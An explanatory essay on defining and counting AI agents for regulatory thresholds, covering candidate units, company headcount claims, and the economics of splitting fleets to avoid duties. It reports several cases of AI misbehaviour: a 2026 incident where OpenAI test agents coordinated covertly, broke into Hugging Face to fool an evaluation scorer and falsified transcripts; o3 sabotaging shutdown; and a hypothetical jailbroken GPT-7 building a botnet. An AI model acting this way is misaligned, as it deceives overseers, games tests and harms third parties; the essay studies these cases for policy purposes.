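# Counting AI Agents and Their Actions When Thresholds Trigger Oversight or Regulation

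## Which rules depend on a count, and what they count today

Many legal duties apply only above a certain threshold. A bank in the United States must report a customer's cash transactions to the Treasury when they total more than $10,000 in a day, and in many countries an employer takes on new obligations when it reaches 50 workers. Laws on artificial intelligence also use thresholds, mostly for computing power or revenue. AI agents are AI systems that take actions over many steps towards a goal with limited human direction. A government worried about large numbers of them could also set thresholds for how many agents a company runs or how much those agents do.

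Such a rule would need a definition of one agent, and no settled definition exists. A company can also copy an agent a thousand times in minutes, and divide a job among the copies or return the work to one agent, all at almost no cost. The rule would have to account for this, a problem that never arose in employment law.

### The parts of a threshold

A threshold rule has five parts: the unit it counts, the level at which a duty begins, the period over which it counts, the responsible party, and the duty itself. In the cash rule, the unit is a dollar of currency, the level is anything above $10,000, the period is one business day, the responsible party is the bank, and the duty is to file a report. Whether the duty applies depends on the period as well as the level. If a customer deposits $6,000 in cash on Monday and another $6,000 on Tuesday, the rule requires no report, but it would if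 the period were a week.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has the same parts. One of its units is a dollar of gross revenue, the level is $500 million, and the period is the preceding calendar year. The responsible party is the developer of a very large AI model, and the revenue total includes that of the developer's affiliates. The duty is to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

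Lawmakers use thresholds for several reasons. The most obvious is that paperwork costs a small firm nearly as much as a large one. A $100,000 annual audit takes 10% of revenue at a company with $1 million in sales, but 0.01% at a company with $1 billion. A threshold exempts the smaller company. It also reduces the regulator's work, since an office with a few dozen staff can read the filings of ten large developers but could do little with those of ten thousand small ones. Finally, a company can tell from its own books whether a threshold applies, whereas a standard such as "poses a serious risk" requires judgement and sometimes a court ruling.

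These counts are clear, but they are only proxies for what lawmakers care about. Revenue, for example, is not dangerous in itself. A proxy works reasonably well as long as it rises and falls with the underlying risk and is expensive to change without changing the activity. Hiring and dismissing people is expensive, as is forgoing revenue, but starting and stopping copies of a program costs little. This is the main reason to be wary of applying the employee threshold to agents.

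### One request, several counts

An invented example shows how many things there are to count. Each morning, a clerk at a food wholesaler asks an AI assistant to check the previous day's supplier invoices and query any errors. That request is the root task, and all the later work follows from it.

The software responds by starting an instance, which is one running copy of a model with its own context (its instructions, history and working memory). The model is the set of weights, the numbers that training produces, and any number of instances can run from it. The first instance divides the invoices among four more, and one of those four starts another to translate a contract. These five are subagents, instances that another instance started to do part of its task. A run is everything one instance does from start to finish, and a transcript records it. The six instances open files, search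 the ledger and send emails. Each such use of a tool is an action, and there are, say, 340 of them. The wholesaler can direct or stop the work, so it is the controller, the person or company to whom a rule would attribute the count.

The wholesaler's manager would probably say that the firm has one agent, while an engineer reading the transcripts would find six. If the first instance runs on an expensive model and the subagents on a cheaper one, the firm is using two models. Over a month of 22 working days, the engineer would count 132 instances and 7,480 actions, although no more than six instances ever ran at once, and the manager would still count one agent. All of these figures are correct, but a threshold of, say, one hundred agents would apply to the wholesaler only if it counted every instance run during the month.

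### What present AI rules count

The main AI laws avoid this difficulty by counting other things, such as training compute. This is the computing used to make a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

| Rule | What it counts | Level | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Training compute | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | The law presumes high-impact capabilities; the provider must notify the European Commission and assess and reduce systemic risks |
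| EU AI Act, Annex XIII | Registered business users in the EU | At least 10,000 | A presumption of high market impact, which the Commission weighs when it designates models as posing systemic risk |
| California SB 53 | Training compute | More than 10²⁶ operations | The developer must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model |
| California SB 53 | Revenue of a frontier developer and its affiliates | More than $500 million a year | The developer must also publish a safety framework |
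| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | One | The developer must report it within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Revenue of a frontier developer | More than $500 million a year | The developer must publish a safety framework |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | One | The developer must report it within 72 hours |
| California AI Transparency Act | Monthly visitors or users of a generative AI system | More than 1,000,000 | The provider must offer a free tool for detecting content that its system made |

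None of the rules in the table counts agents, and almost no law in force anywhere does. A register for agents in Estonia is still a draft. The incident rules come closest to counting what AI systems do, but a single incident is enough to trigger them, so whether they apply depends on how serious the event is.

Much of the EU AI Act does not depend on a count. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, and that a system is high-risk because of its intended use or because it is part of a regulated product. Most agents meet the Act's definition of an AI system, but they are not necessarily high-risk. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Once they apply, a company that sorts job applications with one instance will be in the same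 tier as a company that uses a thousand.

Gardhouse and colleagues call this kind of law artifact-centric because it is built around discrete models and systems, on the assumption that someone can draw a boundary around each at deployment and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards. They argue that such frameworks will probably miss risks that arise only after agents are deployed. Their criticism covers more than counting, and a use-based rule has the advantage that nobody can escape it by rearranging instances. But it leaves a gap, because the Act counts a model above 10²⁵ FLOP as one model whether ten instances of it are running or ten million.

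### Company headcounts in 2026

Companies have begun to publish counts of AI agents as if they were staff. In January 2026 the head of the consulting firm McKinsey said its workforce was 60,000, made up of 40,000 people and 20,000 agents. IBTimes UK's *The 50/50 Future* reports that he then said at a trade show that the number of agents was closer to 25,000, which a company representative confirmed.

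Picker and Shah's *Digital Employees, AI Bootcamps* reported in February 2026 that BNY, a New York bank, had 134 "digital employees" and 48,100 human ones. That is one for every 359 people, compared with one for every 1.6 at McKinsey, a difference of more than two hundredfold. Some of the difference may be real, since the firms do different work. But a digital employee at BNY can be a bundle of agents, as Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025) noted. Microsoft's *The making of a frontier firm*, a case study from May 2026 that puts the number at nearly 140, describes them as "super agents" built from multiple agents. Each digital employee has login credentials, an employee number in the corporate directory and a supervisor who assigns its tasks and reviews its output. Outsiders cannot compare the two firms' counts without knowing how many agents each bundle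 contains.

The largest ratio of the year came from market research. In *144 AI Agents Per Human Employee*, Agrawal (2026) reported 144 agents per employee at midsize companies that have built their own agent systems, and 59 per employee at small businesses that have done so. He notes that these firms are the leading edge and that the agents are not permanent. Most start up for a single task and shut down when it ends, and the ratio counts all of them over "a typical operating period". He doesn't say how long that period is, which undermines the figure more than the choice of unit does. By his method, the wholesaler's single assistant counts as 132 agents over a month and 1,584 over a year, even though it does the same work throughout.

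Surveys of managers give far smaller numbers. According to Scout OS's *12 Agents, and Half of Them Don't Talk to Each Other*, the software company Salesforce surveyed 1,050 corporate IT leaders for a 2026 report and found that the average company ran 12 agents. That is 12 for the whole company, compared with Agrawal's 144 for each employee. The respondents were presumably thinking of named systems that their departments had installed, much as the wholesaler's manager would. The AI Agent Index, a research catalogue, counts at a higher level still. Its 30 agents are products such as ChatGPT Agent, each of which can serve many customers at once. The index notes that definitions of "agent" vary, though most stress autonomy, pursuit of a goal and the ability to finish long, complex tasks. These qualities don't determine where one agent ends and the next begins.

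Other researchers count working time. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents at the AI company worked six times as many hours as employees. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, define an agent as one continuously running session of a model, and estimate how many such sessions the chips produced over about two years could support at once. For an efficient model, they estimate about 1.9 billion sessions, which they equate with the working hours of 8 billion full-time employees. The second number is roughly four times the first because a session runs for 168 hours a week and a full-time employee works about 40.

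An advantage of counting hours instead of heads is that the total need not change when several instances split a job. If six instances each spend ten minutes on a job that would have taken one instance an hour, the total is still an hour. But the amount of work done in an hour varies, because agents can be much faster than people and than one another.

People still quote ratios despite these discrepancies. On 3 December 2026, *AI let ServiceNow reduce headcount* (Kobie, 2026) reported that the chief executive of ServiceNow, a business software company, forecast 2.5 agents for every human in the near future. In May, the programmer Simon Willison, who collects definitions of "agent" on his weblog, had quoted Boris Mann's remark that the phrase "11 AI agents" is meaningless, like saying one has 11 spreadsheets or 11 browser tabs. That goes a little too far, since browser tabs can be counted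 exactly, but the count has no steady relation to the work behind the tabs, which a threshold needs.

### From publicity to regulation

An imprecise count of agents would do much more harm in a statute than in an interview, and at least one writer has proposed something close to a statute that depends on such a count. Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, argues that governments should outlaw large swarms of agents because agents need a human in the loop and people can keep track of only a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten". He points to OpenAI, which had recently set about 10,000 agents on a single mathematical problem.

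No legislature has adopted this proposal. Suppose one did, with a limit of ten agents running at once. The wholesaler's six instances would be lawful. If two clerks made the same request at the same time, twelve instances would be running and the firm would be breaking the law, unless the rule counted named assistants, since the firm has only one. The 10,000 would exceed the limit under nearly any definition, except one that treated the whole swarm as a single agent with many subagents. The choice of unit therefore decides ordinary cases near the limit, and a careless choice could also exempt the swarm.

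After choosing a unit, someone must also decide whose it is. The wholesaler may rent its assistant from a software firm, which buys access to the model from a developer, and any of the three can stop the work. The EU AI Act divides duties among model providers, system providers and deployers, and Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents worsen the gaps in what each of these knows about the others' part. If instances are assigned to the wholesaler, the count leaves out a software firm whose thousand customers each run six. Assigning them to the software firm instead makes it answer for tasks it did not choose. Ownership is simpler inside BNY because every digital employee has a named supervisor. Picker and Shah mention one manager who oversees nine of them along with thousands of people.

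It is unclear how anyone could verify a count of agents, as they can check headcount against payroll or revenue against audited accounts. McKinsey's total changed by a quarter between two statements by the same executive, and only the company's word supports either figure. The problem has started to draw attention in finance, where firms already keep extensive records for their supervisors. Wong (2026) warned in November, in *Who's counting the agent army?*, that agents are multiplying faster than the controls to manage them, and PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) reported in October that brokerage regulators want agents' decisions recorded.

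The easiest unit to verify is not always the most exact. An auditor could check BNY's count in an afternoon by reading the corporate directory, but BNY decides what receives an entry there and how many agents each entry covers. The instance is a more exact unit, but it may last only a few minutes, and afterwards the evidence that it existed is a transcript held by the company under scrutiny.

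## What counts as one agent

A rule about agents could count the models in use, the products on offer, the instances running at a given moment, the runs over a period, the controllers behind the agents, or the groups of instances that pursue the same goals. Each unit suits some duties and gives absurd results for others. A story in *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) shows how much depends on the choice of unit.

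In a story set in 2030, a householder accepts the Claude app's offer to speed up a slow internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself. Some test the network, and others consult an analysis service built on another model, GPT-7. A cluster of Qwens, which are small, cheap open-source agents, examines the router and nearby access points. Alexa, which manages the home's devices, coordinates with them all and reports twenty minutes later that the connection can be 60% better.

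Three months later, two FBI agents visit the house because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without authorisation, which is a felony. The householder asks Claude to investigate. Claude finds that the Qwens consulted MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced mapping service, and that an AI calling itself a particular build of Claude approved one of the routes. Nobody admits to running that build, and the Qwens shut down months ago. Arbel and colleagues ask how many AI actors the story contains.

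### Six candidate units

A count of models is the number of distinct sets of weights in use. It works well for faults that come from training. If a model has learned to try default passwords on any locked router, all its instances will do the same, and retraining the model once can fix them all. But the count is a very poor measure of size. By this count, a student who tries out five small models on a laptop has five agents, while a company running a million copies of one model has one. The count also requires a rule for whether a lightly retrained copy is a new model.

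A deployed product is a named system that a company offers or installs, with its model, instructions and tools. Counting products works well for public warnings, since customers know the name Alexa but seldom know which model is behind it. The count also stays the same when the company changes the model. But the company decides what counts as one product, as BNY does with its "digital employees", and could put forty separate tools under one name and report one product.

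The number of instances running at a given moment measures how much a firm can do at once. A company with 5,000 instances on the telephone can hold 5,000 conversations, whatever it calls the instances. But this count can change with scheduling even when the work stays the same. Ten instances that each check a hundred invoices count as ten if they run at the same time, but as one if they run one after another.

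A count of runs avoids that problem because it covers a whole period. The ten invoice checkers make ten runs either way. The count also includes instances that no longer exist, so it would still include the Qwens when the FBI arrived. But runs differ enormously in length, so a help desk whose agents answer ten thousand short questions a day looks far larger than a laboratory whose single agent spends a week designing a virus.

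Under a controller rule, all the agents that answer to one controller count as one. Starting more instances or rearranging them doesn't change the count, so the rule is well suited to a duty such as naming a person the authorities can call. But it does not measure size, because the wholesaler with six instances and McKinsey with 25,000 agents both count as one. A threshold would still need a quantity to attribute to each controller.

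The last candidate is the goal group, a set of instances that behave as if they were pursuing one coherent set of aims, whoever owns them. If the trading agents of two rival banks begin to fix a price together, the goal group is the only unit that identifies what a regulator would want to stop. But ten thousand instances that serve one company's aims also count as a single group, so a limit on the number of agents would exempt the largest and best-organised swarms.

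### The home network under each rule

The story has eighteen Claudes, including the original, but doesn't specify other numbers. Arbel and colleagues supply some of them in a variant where a stranger bypasses the safeguards of one instance of GPT-7 and tells it to build a network of hijacked machines. That instance starts fifteen Qwens to help, and they lay a trap for an innocent Claude. If both versions have one GPT-7 and fifteen Qwens, and Alexa and MeshBoost are one instance each, there are 36 instances in all. The table attributes each instance to whoever set it to work and leaves out the developers, who might also be able to stop it.

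| Unit of count | The GPT-7 and the Qwens work for the household | The GPT-7 and the Qwens work for a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 5 | 5 |
| Deployed products | 4 | 4 |
| Instances, if all run at once | 36 | 36 |
| Runs, on the first morning | 36 | 36 |
| Controllers | 2 | 3 |
| Goal groups | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |

Some of these totals are less certain than they look. The five models are Claude, GPT-7, Qwen and one each behind Alexa and MeshBoost. If Alexa runs on a version of Claude, as it does today, there may be only four. The products are the Claude app, the analysis service, Alexa and MeshBoost. The Qwens don't count as products because anyone can run an open-source model without a product around it. If the mysterious build of Claude was not one of the eighteen, there were 37 instances and 37 runs.

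The totals for instances and runs match only because the table covers a single morning. If the software repeated the whole job every week, there would be 468 runs in the thirteen weeks before the FBI's visit. But an inspector who counted instances on the day of the visit might find two, Alexa and the Claude instance the householder had just asked to investigate.

The number of goal groups depends on whether MeshBoost was helping the household or had aims of its own, such as collecting data about networks, and there isn't enough information in the story to tell.

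The two versions divide responsibility differently. The household has 35 of the 36 instances in the first version but only 19 in the second (the eighteen Claudes and Alexa), where the stranger has 16. A duty that began at twenty instances would therefore apply to the household only in the first version, even though the householder did the same thing in both and could not have known which was true. A count of instances is of little use to a regulator until someone has established whose they are.

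### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues use the term "thin identification" for tying every action of an AI to the person or company behind it. They compare it to "know your customer" rules, which require banks to find out who their customers are. Thin identification is difficult partly because people who use AI agents risk liability for what the agents do, which gives them a reason to make those actions hard to trace. Agents are also easy to multiply. Arbel and colleagues say that starting a new instance is millions of times easier than stealing a person's identity or setting up a false company.

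Thick identification sorts AIs into lasting units with coherent goals. Arbel and colleagues think the law will need it because holding humans responsible will often not be enough. They give the example of a Wal-Mart employee who commits a murder for which the law can punish only Wal-Mart. The company may have been unable to predict the crime, and it cannot watch every employee all the time, but the employee could have prevented the murder by not committing it.

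They argue that the users of AI agents are in Wal-Mart's position. An agent makes many decisions that nobody reviews, and reviewing them all would cost more than the agent saves. The law should therefore be able to act on the agent directly, for instance by taking away money or computing power that it needs for its goals. This requires only that the agent change its behaviour when the difficulty or consequences of an action change, as agents already do when a tool is slow or unavailable, and not that the agent be conscious.

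Such a penalty must fall on the right agent, which Arbel and colleagues illustrate with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Suppose Anna gets the blame whenever either twin does something wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law needs to treat them as two agents and punish the one who acted. But if each twin is happy as long as either of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to Betty's offences, or give Betty all her property before a court can seize it. The law must then punish both twins to deter them, and Arbel and colleagues conclude that it should treat them as a single agent. On this view, the number of agents depends on how their goals are related.

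They give six reasons why finding that out is difficult. The first is swarms, since it is hard to tell whether Claude's seventeen copies share one set of beliefs and desires or have seventeen. Models from different companies also cooperate, so several models may share one set of goals. Agents also change gradually, like the ship of Theseus, whose crew replaces every plank over time. If an assistant receives new weights in March, new instructions in June and a new memory in September, its owner may still call it the same assistant, even though nothing of the original is left.

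Some agents last for minutes and others for years, and a principle that suits one kind may not suit the other. Copying also makes it harder to decide what counts as one agent, because an operator can copy only the weights, the weights and the instructions, or the entire conversation so far. When two copies continue from the same point, there is no more reason to call one the original than the other. The last difficulty is that nobody can observe an AI's goals directly. Researchers can look at all of a model's weights without knowing what they mean, so they have to infer its goals from its behaviour, and two instances may behave alike for different reasons.

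Most of these difficulties also affect the simpler units. Gradual change makes it unclear when one model becomes another, and short-lived instances are easy to miss. But being unable to observe goals is a much bigger problem for counting goal groups than for counting the other units, since a clerk can count transcripts without understanding them.

### Whether a count has to follow goals

The twins example is a persuasive argument that a penalty must reach everyone who shares the goal, but it doesn't settle how many agents there are. Human law rarely counts people by their goals. A husband and wife who want all the same things are still two people, and a company whose managers quarrel is still one employer. When several people plan a crime together, conspiracy law can hold each of them responsible for what the others do while still treating them as separate people. A court could likewise punish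 both cooperative twins and still count them as two.

Some evidence also suggests that the boundaries of an AI's goals are unstable. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. The model resisted less when the prompt referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted did so more when the researchers added that no other copy existed. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that at least some models extend their self-interest to their copies. They may be right, but goals would then be a poor basis for a threshold. If a sentence in a prompt can affect whether an instance treats its copies as part of itself, a company's count of agents could change when someone edits the prompt.

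Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, owned by people and run by AIs. They expect such a company to develop coherent goals because it would otherwise waste its resources and fail. They do not suggest that officials should examine goals. So even the strongest advocates of thick identity would have the law count registered companies.

The philosopher David Chalmers offers a different account of the unit in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025). He asks what a person is addressing in a conversation with a chatbot, and his answer is closer to the thread of that conversation than to the model or the hardware. The hardware is an unlikely candidate because a single conversation can move between chips in different parts of the world. The model is not much better because it is used in many unrelated conversations at once.

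In the home network, counting threads would give about the same total as counting instances, because each of the eighteen Claudes has its own thread, even though the householder spoke to only one. Two threads with identical goals still count as two, whereas the cooperative twins counted as one, so nobody has to work out the threads' goals to count them. Copying is still a problem, because if someone duplicates a conversation halfway through and continues both versions, the first half belongs to two threads.

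Other scholars doubt that the law needs to distinguish between AIs at all. Arbel and colleagues quote the law professor Jack Balkin, who wrote in 2015 that the key question is how to divide rights and duties "among human beings" when robots and AI systems bring benefits or cause injuries. They reply that this approach leaves a gap wherever no human could reasonably have prevented the harm.

That reply matters less for size thresholds, because the duties they trigger usually fall on companies. If a firm must hire a safety officer once its use of agents passes a certain level, the regulator needs to know which agents are the firm's and how much they do, which it can measure in hours, actions or computing power. The answers are the same whether the firm's 300 instances count as one agent or 300.

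Counting by controller can miss coordination across firms, though. Suppose fifty firms run ten instances each, and all 500 begin to coordinate through a service that the firms happen to share. Each firm's total is small, and none has done anything to pass a threshold. A regulator would notice the coordination only by looking at what the instances were doing together. That is a reason to monitor how agents interact, and perhaps to write a separate rule about it, but it doesn't give the firms a usable definition of one agent.

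### Counting agents in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test was ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some of the tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat. They discovered they could leave one another messages in a shared software repository. Hundreds of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

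OpenAI allowed three outside investigators onto its premises for six days, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they requested records, which OpenAI supplied in stages.

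The investigators began with about 80 transcripts and received about 200 more during their first visit. When they traced a sample of messages back to their authors, they realised that these transcripts covered only a minority of the activity, a share OpenAI later put at roughly 30%. For their third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI searched for every ExploitGym transcript from the relevant week that mentioned the message board and found 1,196, bringing the total to about 1,300. If the inquiry had ended after the second visit, the investigators would have had fewer than 300 agents to count.

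Each transcript covers a single run, so an "agent" in the investigators' figures is a run. By that definition, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them used the message board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 took part in the attack. CPO Magazine reported that 1,206 agents used the board, but Wijk and colleagues give only the rounded figure.

The agents chose their own names on the board, and the investigators were at first unsure whether each name belonged to one agent. They mistook one name for a phase of a project. With a fuller set of transcripts, they could trace nearly any message to the run that wrote it, and they concluded that a name usually referred to one agent. In one exception, an agent admitted to accidentally impersonating another. Some agents began signing their messages cryptographically to prove who they were.

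Two episodes resemble the puzzles about identity. In one, the agent that set up the main board had limited time left, so it passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task, which then directed hundreds of others. Someone counting runs would count two agents, but someone counting by goals could see one agent continuing in a new run. In the other, a technical fault returned an agent to an earlier state, and it then found messages it had no memory of sending. The investigators counted it once, although its memory had split much as copying would have split it.

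Other units give very different totals for the same event.

| Unit of count | Total |
|---|---|
| Controllers | 1 |
| Deployed products | 1 at most |
| Models | 2 |
| Runs that joined the attack | about 700 |
| Runs that used the message board | about 1,200 |
| Runs that OpenAI launched | tens of thousands |
| Goal groups | between 1 and several hundred |

The one controller is OpenAI, which could have stopped every run but did not know that it needed to. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company learned of the breach a week after it happened. OpenAI was the right party to hold responsible because it controlled the agents, but controlling them did not mean it knew what they were doing.

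About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is available to the public. The investigators could not rule out a small contribution from other models. A count of deployed products would therefore miss nearly all the agents. A count of models could also be wrong, because the research model has two names. Wijk and colleagues call it HPIM, while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) uses the name IM1, so a reader who listed the names in both accounts would count the same model twice and find three models instead of two.

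Counting the goal groups is much harder. There are good reasons to count the agents as a single group. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. Some deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. The investigators had an AI classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and it found that 97 wanted to learn about the scorer or gain access to it.

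But the agents also obstructed one another. According to OpenAI, one agent's programs kept blocking a queue that others needed, and the agent ignored their requests to pause. At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. In the same classification of motives, only 21 of the 100 cases showed a wish to help other agents, though the classification may have missed some. OpenAI itself called the swarm "not a perfectly coherent intelligence". Anyone counting goal groups would have to decide how much coherence a group needs, and could defend almost any total.

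The figure of 700 also depends on how participation is defined. To find the participants, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol search the transcripts for attacks on Hugging Face and for activity that clearly served them, such as looking for exposed passwords. An agent that helped only briefly could be included, so a stricter test would have produced a smaller number. The investigators also warn that their AI assistants made mistakes, and that the investigation could not rule out deliberate deception by a model whose own instances had joined the attack.

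Suppose a law had required a special report whenever more than 1,000 agents took part in an incident. OpenAI would have had to file one if taking part meant using the message board, but not if it meant attacking Hugging Face. Outsiders can be least exact about the broadest count, which includes all the runs launched, because OpenAI withheld some of the numbers as commercially sensitive.

### Messages and falsified transcripts

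The investigators had similar trouble counting messages. The board contained about 1.2 million entries, but more than a million of them were pieces of 5,855 files, because the agents had split each file into hundreds or thousands of parts. After reassembling the files, Wijk and colleagues counted over 70,000 messages and files. When they built a second list from the agents' transcripts instead of the board, they counted about 110,000. They think this is too high, largely because it includes messages that agents tried to post and couldn't. Counts from the sender's records and the recipient's can therefore differ by more than half, even when the same people examine both.

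The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained their answers, and some found ways to falsify parts of them. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, or about 7%. All the cases they saw were small and obvious tests. They expect the true share to be somewhat higher, because their search missed some cases, including one by the agent that had founded the board. They found no sign of extensive falsification, though they note that sufficiently skilful falsification might leave no sign.

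This affects some counts more than others. A transcript with a few false entries is still one transcript, so the number of runs would be the same if all 96 were accurate. A count of the actions inside those transcripts could be wrong, because it relies on the entries that the agents learned to change. The investigators could check the transcripts against the message board, a separate record that the agents apparently never managed to alter during the attack. A regulator who received only the transcripts would have had nothing to check them against.

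## Why thresholds reward splitting and merging

Even an accurate count can mislead a regulator, because a company can rearrange its agents before anyone counts them. It can split one activity into parts that each stay below a threshold, or merge several things by presenting them as one. The incentive to do either depends on how the cost of meeting the regulatory duties changes with the number of agents reported.

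Let C(n) be what the duties cost a party that reports n agents, including fees, audits and staff time. A party with no agents pays nothing. Suppose a company divides its agents between two parties, which report a and b of them, and that the division costs s. Splitting pays when

C(a) + C(b) + s < C(a + b).

If combining two existing parties costs m, merging pays when

C(a + b) + m < C(a) + C(b).

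An employer that splits its workforce between two companies needs a second payroll and often a second set of managers. A company that splits its agents the same way needs some legal paperwork and perhaps a second account with the model's developer, and the agents can keep working as before. A company could therefore split its agents for a saving too small to justify splitting a workforce.

### One fleet under four rules

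Suppose a company runs 120 agents and everyone agrees on how to count them. The table uses invented prices to show what the company would pay each year under four rules if it reported as one party or as three parties of 40 agents each.

| Rule | One party of 120 | Three parties of 40 | What the rule rewards here |
|---|---|---|---|
| A $100,000 audit for any party with 50 or more agents | $100,000 | $0 | Splitting |
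| $1,000 for each agent above 50 | $70,000 | $0 | Splitting |
| A $10,000 registration fee for each party | $10,000 | $30,000 | Merging |
| $500 for every agent | $60,000 | $60,000 | Neither |

Splitting 120 agents among three parties of 40 avoids both the audit and the charge on agents above 50, even though all 120 are still at work. The registration fee rewards merging instead, since three separate companies with 40 agents each could save a total of $20,000 by registering as one. Only the equal charge comes to the same total whether the agents are split or merged.

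The audit can also reward merging. Three companies with 60 agents each would pay $300,000 in total for their audits, but only $100,000 if they reported as one party with 180 agents.

These figures exclude the cost of splitting. If each new company costs $30,000 a year to run, the owner of the 120 agents would still create two companies to avoid the audit, spending $60,000 to save $100,000. One new company would not be enough, because one of the two parties would still have at least 60 agents. Under the charge on agents above 50, the owner would create only one new company. The first would save $50,000, but a second would save only $20,000 more, which is less than it costs to run.

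### Notches and kinks

Economists would call the audit threshold a notch, because the total cost jumps there. They would call the charge on agents above 50 a kink, because only the cost of each additional agent jumps. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, studied both in Pakistan's tax records. Each income bracket's rate applied to a person's whole income, so someone who earned slightly more than the limit paid the higher rate on all of it. People with incomes just above each limit could have kept more money by earning less.

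The audit creates a similar range. If each agent brings in $4,000 a year, a company with 49 agents makes $196,000. With 50 agents it makes $200,000 but spends $100,000 of that on the audit. It needs 75 agents before it is better off than with 49. The charge above 50 creates no such range, since the 51st agent brings in $4,000 and costs $1,000.

Taxpayers in Pakistan clustered just below the notches, much as French firms cluster just below 50 employees. But among people who would have been better off earning less, about 90% of wage earners and 50–80% of the self-employed stayed where they were. Kleven and Waseem attribute this to obstacles such as inattention and the difficulty of changing one's working hours. They estimate that without these obstacles, the clusters would be ten times as large for wage earners and two to five times as large for the self-employed.

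In tax data on small businesses in South Africa, Ramadorai and Anagol found sharper clusters among firms that paid a tax practitioner, mainly because those firms faced fewer such obstacles. A company that runs agents would probably face even fewer, because it can start and stop them in minutes.

When Pakistan let wage earners choose a tax schedule with kinks instead of notches in 2008, the clusters at the old notches disappeared, and any new ones at the kinks were too small to be statistically significant. The same change may not work as well for AI agents, because a company can easily divide its fleet among three parties, while a wage earner could not become three taxpayers.

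A kink can give a company with a large fleet more reason to split than the audit does. A company with 1,000 agents would need twenty new companies to escape the audit, at a cost of $600,000, so it would pay the $100,000 for the audit instead. Under the charge on agents above 50, it would owe $950,000, which it could avoid by creating nineteen new companies for $570,000. At these prices, splitting saves money for companies with 50 to 196 agents under the audit rule, and for any company with more than 80 under the charge.

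### Why only an equal charge is neutral

If splitting and merging are free, only a schedule that charges the same amount for every agent avoids rewarding either one. Schedules with gentler steps or several rates still reward at least one of them.

Suppose splitting never pays. Then C(a + b) can never be more than C(a) + C(b), whatever a and b are. If merging never pays either, C(a + b) can never be less than C(a) + C(b). Both conditions hold only if

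C(a + b) = C(a) + C(b).

Let c be the cost for a party with one agent. Two agents must cost C(1) + C(1) = 2c, three must cost C(2) + C(1) = 3c, and so on, so C(n) = cn for every whole number n. Conversely, charging the same amount c for every agent passes the test, because ca + cb = c(a + b).

The same argument works for quantities that come in fractions, such as hours. Two half-hours must cost as much as one hour, so each costs c/2, and a similar step covers every other fraction. For a number that is not a fraction, such as the square root of two, the proof also assumes that costs are never negative. A larger amount then never costs less than a smaller one, so the cost must lie between the costs of fractions slightly below and slightly above that number.

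A neutral rule therefore can't exempt small fleets. If the burden on a party with one agent is zero, then c is zero, and so is the burden on a party with a million agents.

Economists reached a closely related result by studying bankruptcy. *A Problem of Rights Arbitration from the Talmud* (O'Neill, 1980) introduced the problem of dividing a bankrupt firm's remaining money among creditors whose claims exceed it. Creditors might gain by splitting one claim among several names or by presenting several claims as one. O'Neill showed that, under some further conditions, the only rule that prevents both is the proportional rule, which pays everyone the same fraction of their claim.

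*Coalitional manipulations in a bankruptcy problem* (de Frutos, 1999) gives an example in which another rule rewards splitting or merging, depending on how much money is left. Four creditors claim 100, 200, 300 and 400 from a bankrupt firm that has 400 left. A rule that economists derive from the Talmud gives them 50, 100, 125 and 125. If the largest creditor splits the claim of 400 into two claims of 200, each receives 87.5, for a total of 175 instead of 125. If the firm has 700 left, the two smallest creditors receive about 167 between them when they claim separately, but 200 when they claim together.

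Later work showed that the result needs fewer conditions. O'Neill's version required the rule to treat equal claims equally and to respond smoothly to changes in the claims at some point, but de Frutos proved both requirements unnecessary. Calleja and Llerena Garrés (2022), in *Non-manipulability by clones in bankruptcy problems*, showed that it is enough to rule out splitting a claim into identical claims and merging identical claims, as long as the claims are positive whole numbers or fractions. The proof for agents also needs only identical parts, since it builds every fleet from parties with one agent each. A legislature gains little by banning only elaborate arrangements, because dividing 120 agents into three equal groups is enough to defeat a threshold.

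De Frutos shows that payments to creditors discourage splitting when they rise at an increasing rate with the size of the claim. Regulated companies want to pay less, not receive more, so a cost that rises this way encourages them to split, as the charge above 50 agents does. A flat registration fee encourages merging because the cost per agent falls as the fleet grows.

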